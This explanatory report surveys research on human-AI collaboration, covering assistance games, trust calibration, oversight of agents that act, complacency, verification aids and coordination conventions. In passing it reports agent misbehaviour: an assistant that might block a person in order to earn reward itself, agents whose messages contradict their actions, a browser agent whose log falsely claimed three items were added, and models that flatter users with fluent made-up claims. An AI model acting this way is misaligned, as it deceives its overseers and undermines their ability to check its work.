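Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny settings with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. The assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

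An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers note that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the person from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. At each step:

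1. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, given everything both players have done.
2. The network also predicts the person's next action.
3. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, tries out sequences of actions by both players and uses the predictions to estimate their reward.
4. The assistant takes an action that scores well in the search.

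During training, the program compares the predictions with the real plan and the partner's real actions, and adjusts the network.

The assistant needs a realistic partner to practise with. Real people working alone finished 80 per cent of a house in ten minutes. A simulated partner trained to maximise reward finished 99 per cent, while one trained to imitate people finished only 41 per cent because its small errors accumulated. A partner that combined imitation with planning finished 75 per cent. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising partners had learned to help somebody much faster and more consistent than any real player, and they did worst when the researchers paired them with the other simulated partners.

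When the combined model played the builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. Two assistants trained to imitate recorded behaviour, which is roughly how developers train coding assistants, saved only four or five actions.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times: once for practice, then in random order alone, with an imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when AssistanceZero had built a wall too high and they removed a block or two, it removed other wrong blocks itself.

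That is a good example of inferring a rule from one correction, and the players had no way to state the rule in words. But each player had a complete plan on the screen, whereas Ines may not know what her analysis should look like until she has written half of it, so a fixed θ doesn't describe her situation well. Mirsky and colleagues add that an agent's way of representing goals may be unable to express what the person is trying to teach it. A grid of blocks can represent any house in the game, but it is much less clear what could represent a persuasive report.

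### Explanation as repair

An agent and a person sometimes disagree about what to do because they understand the task differently. In a method called *model reconciliation*, the agent uses an explanation to reduce that difference. When its plan makes sense in its own model of the task but not in the person's, the agent looks for a small set of corrections to the person's model that would make the plan sensible there too.

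For example, the agent updates the April table last because the finance department doesn't release the data until four o'clock. Ines needs that table first and doesn't know about the release time, so she assumes the agent has the wrong priorities. A full explanation would cover the agent's order of work for all nine tables, while a reconciling explanation would need only one sentence about the release time.

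This works only if the agent has a fair idea of what Ines believes. If she already knows about the release time and objects because last week's data would be good enough, the agent's explanation doesn't address her objection. In that case the agent's model needs correcting, so she must be able to challenge the agent as well as listen to it. Some disagreements will remain even when both models are accurate, because Ines and Paul can want different things.

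### What people learn about the agent, and how an update can break it

People also build a model of the agent. After a few weeks, Paul may have learned that its totals are reliable but that it sometimes picks an old file, so he checks the file name and not the sums. This makes him quicker without making him careless, as long as the agent keeps failing in the same way.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They could accept the advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer, which neither gained nor lost them money. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting everything earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Workers could make money only by learning where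 Marvin failed. For instance, it might be wrong only about blue squares.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85 per cent of the time. For one group the update was compatible, meaning that the new version made only errors that the old one had also made, such as on small blue squares, and the workers' results improved. For another group the new version made new errors, and the workers did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80 per cent.

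A worker who knows that Marvin gets blue squares wrong, and doesn't accept its advice on them, earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. Suppose the new Marvin gets blue squares right but fails on a different 15 per cent of the objects. If the worker keeps to the old rule, they earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round, losing nearly all their profit even though Marvin's accuracy has risen by five percentage points. They can recover by learning the new pattern, but they have to make expensive mistakes to find it.

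Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of a new version h₂ with an old version h₁ as

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both get right) / (cases h₁ gets right).

A compatibility score of 1 means that an update introduces no new errors. In tests on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, models trained on 5,000 examples were all more accurate than earlier models trained on 200, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, often with little loss of accuracy at first, though high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

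Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a larger jump than most product updates, and the errors in the game followed an unusually tidy pattern. The workers also saw every piece of advice before anything happened, whereas Paul may have stopped checking the tables where the new errors appear. A list of the kinds of task that the old version did correctly and the new one gets wrong would warn him, but a report that average accuracy had risen wouldn't.

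### Training and familiarisation

In the longer version of their study, Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned Marvin's errors more easily when fewer features defined them and when Marvin made them consistently. So an agent that always fails on scanned invoices may be easier to work with than one that fails slightly less often but at random.

Practice can deliberately include the agent's failures. Paul could spend half an hour on old reports in which somebody has recorded the agent's mistakes, and repeat the exercise after each major update. He would do this to learn where to look for mistakes, which a demonstration of the agent's successes can't teach him.

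Training can also involve both the person and the agent. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews studies in which people and machines adapt to each other. One study, with 48 participants, used *perturbation training*, in which a person and a robot practise varied versions of a task to develop joint strategies for new ones. In another, 69 people worked with a robot on carrying a table. The field is young, with more than half of the reviewed work dating from the last four years the review covers. Researchers don't yet use terms such as "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" consistently.

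*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) discusses a different kind of training, in general skills for working in a team with an agent. These skills could still apply after the agent is updated, which is an advantage over knowing a particular agent's errors. For example, asking what the agent is about to change is a good habit whichever model it runs on.

### Does it help if the agent models its partner?

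*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent is a better partner when it has a *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Theory of mind is mutual when both partners do this. People played a burger kitchen game based on Overcooked with an agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Only one of the agent's two versions had a separate module that regularly reviewed the game, described the person's habits and apparent plans in a short text, and recommended how the agent should adapt.

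Each person played three games with each version. The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups, which differed in who could send messages. People chose from 11 ready-made messages, and the agent wrote its own in fewer than ten words. Of the 80 participants, 68 provided usable data. The table shows the average of participants' best scores.

| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
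|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Inferring beliefs made no significant difference to the scores. Communication significantly lowered them, which was unexpected. Teams that couldn't send messages did best, and teams in which both members could send them did worst.

The participants' comments partly explain this. They controlled the cook with the keyboard and had to click on messages with the mouse, which took time away from cooking. Most sent fewer than one message per game on average, and many found it hard to pay attention to the agent's messages and watched what it did instead. But the workload can't be the whole explanation, because people in the "both" group hardly used their extra option, yet scored lower than those in the "only the agent" group. With 16 to 18 people per group, some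 of the difference may come from who happened to be in which group.

The module had looked more useful in an earlier test with a scripted partner, in which the agent averaged 136 points with it and 115.5 without it. But that test had only ten games per version, and the scores varied so much that the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could account for it. If the effect was real, people may have cancelled it out by adapting to whichever agent they had, which a scripted partner can't do. There was also little to infer in the kitchen, since both players could see every ingredient, order and movement. A good guess might be more useful in the shared folder, where nobody can see what Ines is about to do with a table, and a stronger language model might also help.

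People agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module, although they didn't know which version they were playing with. Many judged this by whether the agent did something useful that they weren't already doing. Zhang and colleagues found that people can feel better understood while the score stays the same, so a designer who measures only one of the two may draw the wrong conclusion. Some participants also noticed that the agent's messages didn't match its actions, which is worse than no messages for anyone who plans around them.

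### Writing down who knows what

In the kitchen, people could watch their partner, but in longer tasks one member may know something important that never reaches the result. Kotalwar and colleagues studied this using the Collaborative Gym workspace and 38 archaeology tasks from DiscoveryBench, a set of data-analysis problems. In a typical task, the team has to find the century in which house sizes and the number of daggers fell together for the second time. The team examines the data, runs calculations and submits a written answer.

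Each team had one agent and up to two simulated partners, which stood in for people. One partner had instructions to focus on the data, such as choosing variables and checking calculations. The other acted as a researcher and focused on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. The study compared 13 arrangements and ran each task three times in each, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

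They tested two ways of organising the team:

- **Shared memory.** Before starting, the team writes down who knows what, whom to trust on which matters, how to coordinate the work and what evidence the answer needs. Everyone can consult this record during the task, but nobody can change it.
- **Approval gates.** In the full version, the team uses its shared memory to decide which actions need a member's approval, and whose. All other actions go ahead as usual.

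The researchers also tried each mechanism on its own. In the gates-only version, they assigned approvers in advance by type of action, so it differs from the full version in more than its lack of memory.

The agent working alone scored 0.71 out of 1. The teams scored as follows:

| Arrangement | Agent and data specialist | Agent and researcher | Agent and both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
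| Shared memory only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gates only, approvers set in advance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Shared memory and gates | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Without added structure, the largest team did worst. It exchanged more messages than the pairs, and its members did more work, but less of this improved the answer. This is *process loss*, the gap between what a team's members could achieve and what they do achieve when coordination is poor. In the task about houses and daggers, both partners contributed, but the answer still used an unsuitable method of smoothing the data. In the organised team, the agent could edit the answer only after the data specialist had validated the evidence and the researcher had checked that the answer fitted the question.

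Combining shared memory with gates, where somebody had to approve each important step, raised the three-member team's score by 0.13. Neither did as well alone. With only the memory, the members shared the initiative more evenly, but the agent didn't have to act on what they said. This may be why the pair with the researcher talked more and scored lower. With only the gates, the team hadn't discussed who was best placed to approve each step.

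The organised team scored 0.13 higher than the same team without structure, but only 0.05 higher than the agent alone. The averages for the organised team and the lone agent each have a standard error of 0.05, so it isn't clear that the team did better. On a separate measure of how well the recorded work supported the answer, the lone agent still scored higher, with 0.28 against 0.23. The organised team also needed about 18 messages per session, compared with six for the unstructured team, and Paul would take longer to read the extra 12 than a language model, which can read them in seconds.

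The main limit is that one language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every member of the team, including the "people". The data specialist had different instructions from the agent but no training or experience that the agent lacked. A record of who knows what should matter more when the members really know different things, as a real archaeologist and an agent would. The simulated partners also saw only their own past actions, while the agent saw everybody's. Some of the process loss may therefore have come from the partners' poor awareness of the current state, which would be less of a problem for people looking at the same screen.

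Kotalwar and colleagues present the simulations as a way to find ideas worth testing with people. One idea to test with the folder would be a short note in which Paul, Ines and the agent agree who can say whether the data are final and who has to release a table before anyone changes it. But the note in the experiment stayed fixed once work began, and a fixed note would be out of date if Ines had handed her section to somebody else by Friday morning.

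## How much should people rely on an agent that acts?

Paul knows that the agent is good at totals and bad at choosing files, but he still has to decide how much of its work to accept without looking. He might as well make the tables himself if he's going to check every cell, but without any checks a wrong exchange rate can reach the client.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does, whether they accept, delegate, check or intervene. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. People may trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. Paul may distrust the agent but still use its table because it is a quarter to five and he is short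 of time.

Surveying people about their trust in an AI system is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), explaining about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Researchers call this kind of failure *misuse*. They call the opposite failure *disuse*, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. More trust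 would have helped the mills, but it would not have made the ship safer.

Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system in three ways:

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the agent's accuracy ranges from 60 to 99 per cent across different kinds of table, but Paul expects between 85 and 90 per cent for all of them, his trust has poor resolution.
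- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows a particular function (*functional* specificity) or a particular moment (*temporal* specificity). Paul might trust the agent's totals but not its choice of files, and trust both less while the sales system is being repaired.

A person's trust in an agent can be calibrated on average but lack specificity, meaning that it doesn't match the agent's reliability on each task. Suppose the agent gets 99 per cent of totals right and picks the right file 81 per cent of the time. If Paul expects 90 per cent for both, he is right on average, but he wastes time checking totals and misses wrong files because he checks the agent's file choices too little.

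People seem less willing to let an agent act for them than to take its advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people saw three AI advisers' answers to everyday moral dilemmas, then chose which, if any, they would use for new tasks. They chose none 12 per cent of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38 per cent of the time when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so the study measured what people said they would do, and people in a hurry may be less careful.

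### The standard measures for advice

Experiments on AI advice often ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their mind. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person ended up right) / (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

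Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person stayed right) / (all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

Suppose Ines estimates 100 sales figures before she sees the agent's estimates. In 20 cases she is wrong and the agent is right, and she switches to the right answer in 15 of them (75 per cent). In 10 cases she is right and the agent is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4 of them (40 per cent). She takes good advice fairly well but gives in too easily to bad advice. Both rates are necessary, because someone who always follows the agent scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second.

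A change to the system can make people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to switch to correct advice when explanations included examples than when they listed influential features. But they were less likely to keep their own answer against wrong advice when given examples than when given no explanation. The size of the second effect is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent.

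These measures don't work for most agents that act. When Paul asks for a new table, he has no table of his own to compare it with, and making him produce one first would defeat the purpose of asking. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts the measures to cases of initial disagreement, because agreement doesn't clearly show that a person relied on the system. Paul has no initial answer that could disagree with the agent's. He may not even know that the agent made a choice, for instance between two sales files. And if the agent has already sent the email, Paul can't undo that by changing his mind.

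### Delegation, checking and intervention

A measure of reliance on action has to start from what people do before, during and after the agent's work. Mirsky and colleagues recommend judging trust by appropriate delegation, verification and intervention instead of by whether users approve. For the folder, this could mean the following:

| What Paul does | Too much reliance | Too little reliance |
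|---|---|---|
| Delegates a task | He lets the agent choose the final sales file, which it often gets wrong | He adds up 4,000 rows by hand |
| Checks an action | He approves an email to the client without opening it | He recalculates totals that the agent has never got wrong |
| Intervenes | He lets a harmful action through | He stops a sound action |

Each row needs two rates, just as advice does. For delegation, they are the share of suitable tasks that Paul hands over and the share of unsuitable ones that he keeps. For checking, they are how often he examines risky actions and how often he examines harmless ones. For intervention, they are the share of harmful actions he stops and the share of sound actions he lets through. Measuring these rates doesn't require Paul to have had his own answer.

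Suppose the agent attempts 100 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Paul stops 6 of the harmful ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones.

- He stops 6 / 10 = 60 per cent of the harmful actions.
- He wrongly stops 9 / 90 = 10 per cent of the sound actions.

Only 6 of Paul's 15 stops were justified. He made the right decision on 6 + 81 = 87 actions, fewer than the 90 that someone who never intervened would have got right. But this comparison gives the same weight to a wrongly delayed table and a wrong email to the client.

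Whether this is good oversight depends on how much each error loses. In the earlier comparison of acting, asking and waiting, a sound action was worth 5 units, so stopping one loses 5. An unwanted email did 100 units of harm, and an unwanted table did 5. The table gives the total loss over 100 actions.

| Policy | Emails | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
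| Paul's oversight, if checking is free | 4 × 100 + 9 × 5 = 445 | 4 × 5 + 9 × 5 = 65 |
| Paul's oversight, if each check costs 1 | 545 | 165 |
| Stop everything | 90 × 5 = 450 | 90 × 5 = 450 |

For tables, Paul's oversight does more harm than good, even before counting his time. He would do better to let every table through and repair the bad ones afterward. For emails, he prevents more than half of the loss, but after counting his time, the total loss would be smaller if the agent weren't allowed to send emails at all.

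If Paul became much stricter and stopped 9 of the 10 harmful emails, he might also stop 36 of the 90 sound ones. His loss would fall to 1 × 100 + 36 × 5 = 280, or 380 with checking included, so delegating emails would now be worthwhile. The same strictness would raise the loss on tables to 185, even before checking is included. Even a wrongful-stop rate of 40 per cent is acceptable for emails, because sending a harmful email adds 20 times as much loss as stopping a sound one.

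These rates are hard to measure. A log records Paul's 15 stops but not the 4 harmful actions he missed, so somebody has to review a sample of what he let through. Timing also matters, because if two of his six justified stops came after the email had gone out, he prevented only four harmful actions. And 10 harmful actions are too few for a reliable estimate, since stopping 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent.

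### What happened when people joined in planning and execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether giving people more to do improves their judgement of the agent. The study had 248 participants and used an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model. The agent first wrote a plan in steps, then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

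The experiment had four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct result. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a person trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted any other.

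Editing the plan didn't improve calibration, which was about 50 per cent in all four groups. A person who trusted every plan would also have scored about 50 per cent, because the agent's original plans were good in three tasks and flawed in the other three. People came close to trusting every plan. Depending on the group and task, trust was calibrated for 75 to 97 per cent of people when the original plan was good, but for only 3 to 27 per cent when it was flawed.

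The measure exaggerates their mistake, however. In the credit card task, the agent working alone got the right result 78 per cent of the time from a plan with a medium rating, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the result. The plan for the Japan trip had the top rating, so people who trusted it counted as well calibrated. Yet the agent working alone carried it out correctly only 6 per cent of the time, often because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Trust in a plan and trust in the agent's execution of it need separate measures. He and colleagues did measure execution separately, and that measure didn't improve with involvement either.

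The effect on results depended on whether there was something to fix:

- In the currency task, the agent had put two transactions into one step and always failed without help with the plan. Editing the plan raised success to between 10 and 13 per cent.
- In the alarm task, the plan was already correct. Success was 89 to 95 per cent when people left the plan alone and 75 to 82 per cent when they could edit it.
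- For the Japan trip, involving people in execution raised success from 6 per cent or less to about 22 per cent.

Across all tasks, the group that could do both had an average success rate of 56 per cent, against 54 per cent for the group that could do neither. Involvement also made the work more demanding. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Still, the results suggest asking people to intervene where the agent is likely to fail, rather than at every step.

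### Complacency when errors are rare

Paul has good reason to check less as the agent improves. If a share r of its actions is harmful, he catches a share q of those he checks, each does harm H and each check costs k, checking every action is worthwhile when

r × q × H > k.

This ignores sound actions that he stops by mistake. With q = 0.6, H = 100 and k = 1, he should check every email if more than about 1.7 per cent are harmful. For tables, with H = 5, the threshold is 33 per cent. An employee who stops checking a very reliable agent may simply be making this calculation.

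Both q and r change over time. Getting used to a reliable agent can lower q, and an update can raise r. If Paul rarely checks, finding no errors doesn't show that the agent is still reliable.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent that changed the file directly. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it had an error that the check missed. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

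People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed an error. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so five more minutes of checking might not have been enough.

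A visible failure seems to have made people more careful briefly. They fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the order of the tasks made no overall difference, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks in this experiment. People might well do worse in an office where it is wrong only once a month. One participant in the interviews before the experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

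A trusting personality doesn't fully explain complacency. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53 per cent of automation failures, compared with 19 per cent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do.

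### Confidence without evidence

People also use an agent's manner to judge its work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models encourage this because they state made-up claims as fluently as facts and can't reliably express uncertainty. Models also tend to agree with their users, so Paul may take the agent's agreement as support for a view he suggested to it. A human colleague who sounded equally sure of everything would soon lose credibility, but the agent is often right, so its tone is harder to discount.

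The way an AI system displays its advice, as well as the wording, can make people confident in it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI system that combined a photo with written specifications. Some people saw what the system concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the system's final advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether the two sources agreed or not. Seeing the sources agree still made people more likely to follow the advice, and seeing them disagree didn't help people reject errors.

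Outside this experiment, agreement between sources can be good evidence, so it was reasonable for people to use it. It is less useful when the sources can share a mistake. Two summaries of the same outdated sales file will agree with each other, and so will two agents if the second reads the first one's notes. An "AI employee" label may also have led some managers to check the work less carefully, even though the label gave them no information about its quality.

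Incident reports suggest that overreliance also happens outside laboratories. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 AI incidents reported from 2015 to 2025. Incidents involving overreliance became more numerous as AI spread and made up a sustained share of the total. The count depends on what people choose to report, so it can't show how often overreliance happens.

### Which remedies work?

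*Stated uncertainty* is useful if it varies with the agent's real chance of being right. When the agent says it is 70 per cent sure, it should be right about 70 per cent of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues report that uncertainty indicators affect how much people overrely, but that reliable ones are harder to calculate for language models than for older systems that made simple predictions. Paul also can't tell from a number what to check. He can if the agent says, "I used the April file because its name says 'final', but there is a newer one." An experiment cited by He and colleagues found that even well-calibrated trust may not improve the result, because the person also has to know something the agent doesn't.

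*Visible plans* let people catch a misunderstood request before the agent acts. But people may take the plan as proof of what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The results for the Japan trip show why that is risky.

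Showing people every step hasn't worked much better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the basket contained only two. In the second, participants compared three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process was reasonable.

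The third study tested a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. The table compares the checklist with the ordinary log.

| | Ordinary log | Checklist with links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

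The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of the 48 in each condition. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, people saw a green tick.

The evidence for *easy verification* is stronger when people can compare a claim with an independent source. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts deciding debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. For each legal requirement, it recommends an answer and links to the passage or table in the case files that supports it. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster than those without it.

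The court assistant only gives advice, and lawyers had defined the requirements beforehand. The trial compared it with no assistant, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citations. Still, it suggests that the agent working in the folder should link each new total to the rows it added up, so that Paul can compare the two without reading how the agent did the task. A link can't reveal a source that the agent never looked for, which was one of the complaints in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study.

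Another possibility is to require *extra effort before acceptance*. Mishra and colleagues cite work on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they accept advice. It reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Paul might accept having to type the client's name before an email goes out, but he would resent a similar step for every table.

*Gradual extension of autonomy* means letting the agent do more without approval as it builds up a record of safe actions. None of the experiments above tested this, but simple statistics can show how long the record has to be. If the agent has completed n similar actions without a harmful one, the true rate of harmful actions could still plausibly be as high as about 3 / n. After 30 harmless emails, that upper limit is 10 per cent, as in the example with Paul. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300.

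This assumes that somebody checked all 300 properly, that the next emails will be like the earlier ones, and that the agent hasn't changed. The agent's record with tables is also weak evidence of how well it handles emails. Paul's office may never send 300 similar emails before the agent's next update. In that case, it should keep reviewing each one before approving it, however good the agent's record looks.

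### When should the agent defer to a person, or question them?

People make mistakes too, and an agent that always defers to them will carry out those mistakes. In the alarm task, allowing people to edit a correct plan led to worse results. The agent might have prevented some of the damage by comparing the edited plan with the original request and asking about any missing requirements.

The agent's reliance on people therefore needs to be well calibrated, and we can measure it in much the same way. Suppose Paul gives 50 instructions in a month, and 5 rest on a mistake that the agent has enough information to notice. If it questions 4 of those and 9 of the other 45, it catches 80 per cent of the mistakes and needlessly questions 20 per cent of the sound instructions. Whether that is too many needless questions depends on how disruptive a question is and how much harm an instruction could do,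 as does the choice between acting and asking.

How an agent should handle a disagreement also depends on what the disagreement is about. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about facts, which calls for inquiry, from competing proposals, which call for deliberation, and conflicting interests, which may require negotiation. If Paul says that the April file is final and the agent has found a newer one, it should show him the newer file. If he prefers a short summary and the agent's draft is long, the agent has nothing to investigate and should shorten the draft. If Paul wants the table now and Ines wants it left alone until three, the agent shouldn't simply defer to whoever asked last.

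After raising a factual objection, the agent can usually follow Paul's decision if he has the authority to make it and can reverse it later. It should insist on an answer before emailing a figure it has good reason to think is wrong. It should refuse if he asks for something he has no right to authorise. The system that pulls a fighter aircraft out of a dive overrides the pilot, but only in one narrowly defined emergency when there is no time to ask, whereas an agent that suspects a mistake in a quarterly report nearly always has time to ask.

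The agent should also hand work back when it can't do it well, without waiting for Paul to notice. In earlier studies cited by He and colleagues, teams benefited more consistently when the AI decided what to pass to the person than when the person decided what to pass to the AI. One possible reason is that the agent can assess every case as it comes in, whereas Paul has to decide what to delegate before he has looked at it. Handing work back works only if the agent recognises the cases it is likely to get wrong and Paul has time for them when they arrive.

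## How well do agents coordinate with people in real time and in physical space?

An agent that suspects a mistake in a quarterly report has time to ask about it, but two people carrying a sofa down a staircase have to respond to each other within a second or so. Each learns what the other wants mostly from how the sofa moves. Researchers have studied this kind of coordination mainly in games and simulated homes, where they can record every movement.

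### What real time adds

In the shared folder, the agent can leave a question for Paul and do something else until he answers, but in a kitchen the situation keeps changing while each party decides. Waiting can also do harm in physical space, although the rule for acting, asking and waiting gave it a value of 0. For example, an agent that stands still in a narrow corridor is in somebody's way.

Both parties also move at once, so each has to act on a guess about what the other will do. Messages may not help much at this speed. In Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen study, teams that could send messages scored lower than teams that couldn't. People therefore read intentions from movement, and an agent has to do the same.

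Carroll and colleagues give an example from Overcooked. A person stands near a finished soup and seems to be going for a plate. The quickest plan would be for the person to fetch an onion for the other pot while the agent serves the soup. If the agent assumes the person will follow that plan, it also goes for a plate, and nobody fetches the onion.

### Private conventions

Developers have trained very strong players of Go and other competitive games by *self-play*, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. Expecting perfect play from others does little harm in a competitive game, but it can lead to a poor result in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the agent picks a move that earns 3 points against a perfect opponent and 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, it picks a move that would earn both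 players 8 points with a perfect partner, but it gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

Copies can also settle on habits that a stranger has no way of knowing. Suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen score 10 if both walk clockwise, 10 if both walk anticlockwise, and 0 if they keep meeting head-on. Self-play looks for the policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) that maximises

S(π, π),

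the expected score of the policy paired with itself. Either direction gives 10, so training may produce either. If half of all training runs end with clockwise agents and somebody pairs agents from separate runs, they will score 5 on average. Researchers call this test *cross-play*.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would understand immediately.

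In 2019 Carroll and colleagues measured how badly such agents do with other partners. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. They trained an agent to play with this model and compared it with agents trained by self-play or in a population of other agents. The self-play agents did very well with themselves but much worse with a second imitation model, built from different recordings. The agent trained with a human model did much better with this second model. It also did better with real people in most kitchens, but the advantage was smaller and only sometimes statistically significant.

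The human model was crude. It sometimes repeated the same useless action, such as walking into its partner, until the researchers added a rule that made it move at random when stuck. Even so, agents that practised with this model were better prepared to work with people than agents that practised with copies of themselves.

### Practising for strangers

Recording people for every new task is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to prepare an agent without human data. The usual test is *zero-shot coordination*, in which an agent works with a partner it has never met, with no practice together. Instead of S(π, π), the training maximises the average score over a pool of partners P:

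E[ S(π, π_p) ], with each partner π_p drawn from P.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced *fictitious co-play*, in which a new agent trains with a pool of partner agents from several separate runs of self-play. The pool includes copies saved early, midway and late in training, so the new agent trains with both weak and skilled partners.

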